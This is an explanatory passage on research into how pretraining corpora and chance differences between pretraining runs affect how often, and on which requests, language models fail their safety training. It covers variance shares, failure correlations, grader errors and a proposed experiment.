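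The choice of corpus explained 49 percent of the variance in how often a model failed. Differences between pretraining runs on the same corpus explained 32 percent, and the order of the safety training explained the remaining 19 percent. The alignment data was held constant, so the corpus's large share supports the idea that pretraining limits alignment training. But the estimate of that share is rough, with a 95 percent interval from 12 to 70 percent.

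The corpus had much less influence on which requests a model failed on. If particular gaps in a corpus caused particular failures, two models trained on the same corpus should fail on the same requests, and models trained on different corpora should fail on different ones. Chang and colleagues compared each pair of models request by request:

| What the two models shared | Correlation between their failures |
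|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same corpus, but separate pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the corpus nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

Pretraining again on the same corpus lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the corpus as well lowered it by only another 0.032. Most of the disagreement between models therefore came from chance differences between pretraining runs, such as the random starting numbers and the order of the text. Even when the researchers repeated a run with the same starting numbers and text order, the correlation was only 0.844, because tiny differences in the processors' calculations grow during training.

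A model's failure on one request is weak evidence that its corpus lacked something relevant, because another model trained on the same text might well have refused. The overall failure rate is better evidence, but a rate from a single model is noisy too. When Chang and colleagues compared two corpora using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23.4 percent of the time, judged against the average of all six models per corpus.

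The study's 25 corpora differ in their sources, filtering and deduplication, but nobody designed them to lack a particular behaviour. If they all had too little of the same thing, comparing them couldn't reveal it. The 49 percent figure also doesn't identify which feature of a corpus made the difference. The automatic grader missed many refusals and put the average failure rate at 52.8 percent, which a check against human labels lowered to 27.8 percent. Chance variation in pretraining may also affect a model with a billion weights more than a much larger one.

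This noise also matters for the other experiments. Chang and colleagues found that a typical model's failure rate estimates the rate for its corpus with a standard error of 3.44 points, so the difference between two single models has a standard error of about 4.9 points. Tice and colleagues were able to pretrain only one model per corpus. If their test is about as noisy, the fall from 45 to 9 percent is far too large to be due to chance, but the rise from 45 to 51 percent could easily be.

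An experiment that varied both pretraining and alignment data would separate the two explanations better than anything published so far. Researchers could pretrain small models on two corpora that differ only in how often writers admit that they don't know something, then train copies of each model on either a few or many examples of such admissions. If the larger set of examples brought both groups to the same level, the limit would have been too little alignment data. If the models from the poorer corpus still did worse with the larger set, the limit would be in pretraining. With three pretraining runs per corpus, the standard error of the comparison would fall to about 2.8 points, so a difference of less than 5 or 6 points could still be chance.
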